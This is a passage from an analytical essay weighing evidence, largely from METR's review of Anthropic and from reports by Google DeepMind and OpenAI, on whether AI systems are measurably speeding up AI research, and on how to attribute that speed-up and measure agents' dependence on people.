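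The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. The comparison also depends on whether the earlier period was typical. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would appear to be 1.9 times. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and Anthropic's usual pace was 13 points a year, the real acceleration would be about 1.5 times.

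Unreleased models make a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible. The public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, after which progress continued as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the internal models rule out that explanation, and adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

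Most of METR's team settled on a twofold gain for well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work, and better benchmarks may not settle the question soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

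The conclusion relies partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said that publishing these could help other developers go faster. METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

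METR has some reasons to be gentle with Anthropic. Its future access depends on the companies it assesses, and Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. However, METR took no payment for the work. Mowshowitz also notes that its staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the result was probably not wishful thinking.

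### Dividing the credit

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI has contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

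AI's share seems to have been smaller at first. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic investigated the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes its finding that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible but said it could not publish the details. If the finding is right, someone who saw only the benchmark scores could easily have mistaken a human breakthrough for recursive self-improvement.

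Computing power is the hardest factor to separate. METR is confident that computing power for training did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration, but laboratories also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to run the tests. Counting this growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

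Tadepalli uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 · C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human and AI together, and C is the computing power available for research. Suppose both double, so that progress also doubles. Twice the labour alone would have raised the pace by 46 per cent, and twice the computing power alone by 37 per cent. The remaining 17 points come from having both.

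Any percentage of the speed-up credited to AI is therefore partly a matter of convention. Adding the extra labour first gives labour 46 per cent of the credit. Removing it from the finished combination reduces the pace from 2 to 1.37, which suggests a share of 63 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but if some of the extra labour came from hiring, AI's share is lower than either figure.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and that more revenue pays for more computing power. Better models therefore help to build their successors even if they do no research, because customers pay to use them. This feedback loop stops if the supply of chips or customers runs out.

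Even if the figure of 80 per cent is accurate, it does not establish that acceleration is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimated AI's effect on research at 9 per cent per index point and thought self-sustaining acceleration would require 15 per cent. METR's finding suggests that the effect has grown since then, but does not show that it has reached 15 per cent. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

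### A threshold that Anthropic met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The dispute over whether the company had reached it came down to small differences between uncertain numbers. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

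METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's earlier review (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report for relying on a staff survey that gave little evidence either way, and for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

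On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows either basis. Anthropic's forecast deserves some weight because the company can see evidence that outsiders can't, but it isn't a further observation of AI speeding up research. Cotra, reading METR's report and the policy, thought Anthropic had already met the threshold.

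Anthropic's published numbers aren't necessarily too high, because the company has reasons both to overstate and to understate them. A company that plans to sell shares benefits from a reputation for rapid progress, and Anthropic also uses its figures to argue that the world should be able to slow AI development. But admitting that a model has crossed a safety threshold invites scrutiny.

### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

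Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

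About seven weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term in the weakest of its common senses, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

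Both accounts may be true, because AI might be helping just enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose research gets 20 per cent less productive in a year and AI makes researchers 25 per cent more productive. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the index rises as fast as before, even though AI made a major contribution. Whether steady or rising, the rate of progress is therefore weak evidence of how much AI contributes.

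Things may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have overstated the abilities of the technology his company sells. The October report has the advantage of using an index and a count of code changes. But Google also had reasons to publish a reassuring result while the public was worrying about self-improving AI, and it created the index itself, as Anthropic did with its own.

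### OpenAI's research intern

In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September. The announcement on its own deserves some caution, because OpenAI both chose the goal and measured whether it had been met. The definition is also modest, since a person still has to define the task and direct the work. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

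The supporting data mostly describe how much researchers use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher was using agents worth more than $600 a day at customer prices. The research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. These figures measure activity, so an agent that makes no progress in eight hours counts as much as one that makes a discovery.

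The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too. On 7 August, the company placed unplanned restrictions on work on a new model, Astra, for security reasons. In the following week, researchers used 59 per cent less computing power for training experiments on models of this class, and experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Computing power was evidently scarce, with plenty of other experiments waiting for it, which suggests that the supply of ideas was not the main constraint.

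OpenAI's most useful record on minimum competence is how often people had to intervene in its agents' work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks when the outcome was clear. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

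If an agent finishes 45 per cent of such tasks unaided, it has less than a 2 per cent chance of finishing five in a row without help. This figure partly overstates the difficulty, because a person may step in to save time when the agent would have recovered alone, and an agent can try again after a failure. But it also leaves out some of the difficulty, because people had chosen the tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That isn't strong evidence by itself, because a decision takes few words, but it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities.

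#### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, tracks the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training. OpenAI used its own code as the text. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025.

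Under standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power used in training, loss should fall more and more slowly if computing power grows by the same factor each year. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fifth of the loss that is still avoidable, the avoidable loss goes from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64, so the first increase removes 0.2 and the second only 0.16. A sevenfold acceleration means that something else changed, such as the training methods, the data or the size of the jumps in computing power.

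A better method reduces the loss by the same amount whether a person or an agent thought of it, so the loss can't be used to tell which was responsible. OpenAI's post says that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which leaves open how much it contributed in 2026. A low loss also doesn't directly show that a model can choose a good research question, although predicting text well usually goes with other abilities.

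### Mixed teams and the minimum

Anthropic's models were still below human level at choosing goals while the pace of progress was probably doubling. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff reported "signs of life". If METR is even roughly right about AI's share, systems that fall short of experts can help a team of people and AI work faster. Any minimum level of ability needed for that kind of help would then be below expert level, and AI companies would already have passed it.

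These records don't show whether such systems could keep going without people. Two companies could each have AI writing 80 per cent of their code and a pace of progress that has doubled. If the agents at one would choose slightly worse projects than the staff do, progress there would slow a little without people. If the agents at the other would spend months on projects that lead nowhere, its progress would stop. Yet as long as both companies keep their staff, they could publish identical figures for code, experiments and benchmark scores.

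A falling rate of human intervention would only partly help to tell them apart. People may correct agents less often because the agents have improved, or because nobody has time to read everything they produce. The remaining interventions could also be the ones that matter most. If a researcher steps in once a month to abandon a hopeless project, the laboratory will look almost fully automated in the records, even though it still depends on that researcher.

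A company could measure how much its agents depend on people by giving two groups the same computing budget for several months. In one group, people would choose and judge the work, while in the other, agents would work alone. The company would then compare the resulting models on tests that neither group had seen. Repeating the experiment with an older generation of agents would show whether better agents need less help or only work faster. This would be expensive because the company would have to give computing power to a group it expected to do worse. But even from a small version, limited to one part of training, it would learn more about the minimum competence agents need than from another year of figures on merged code.
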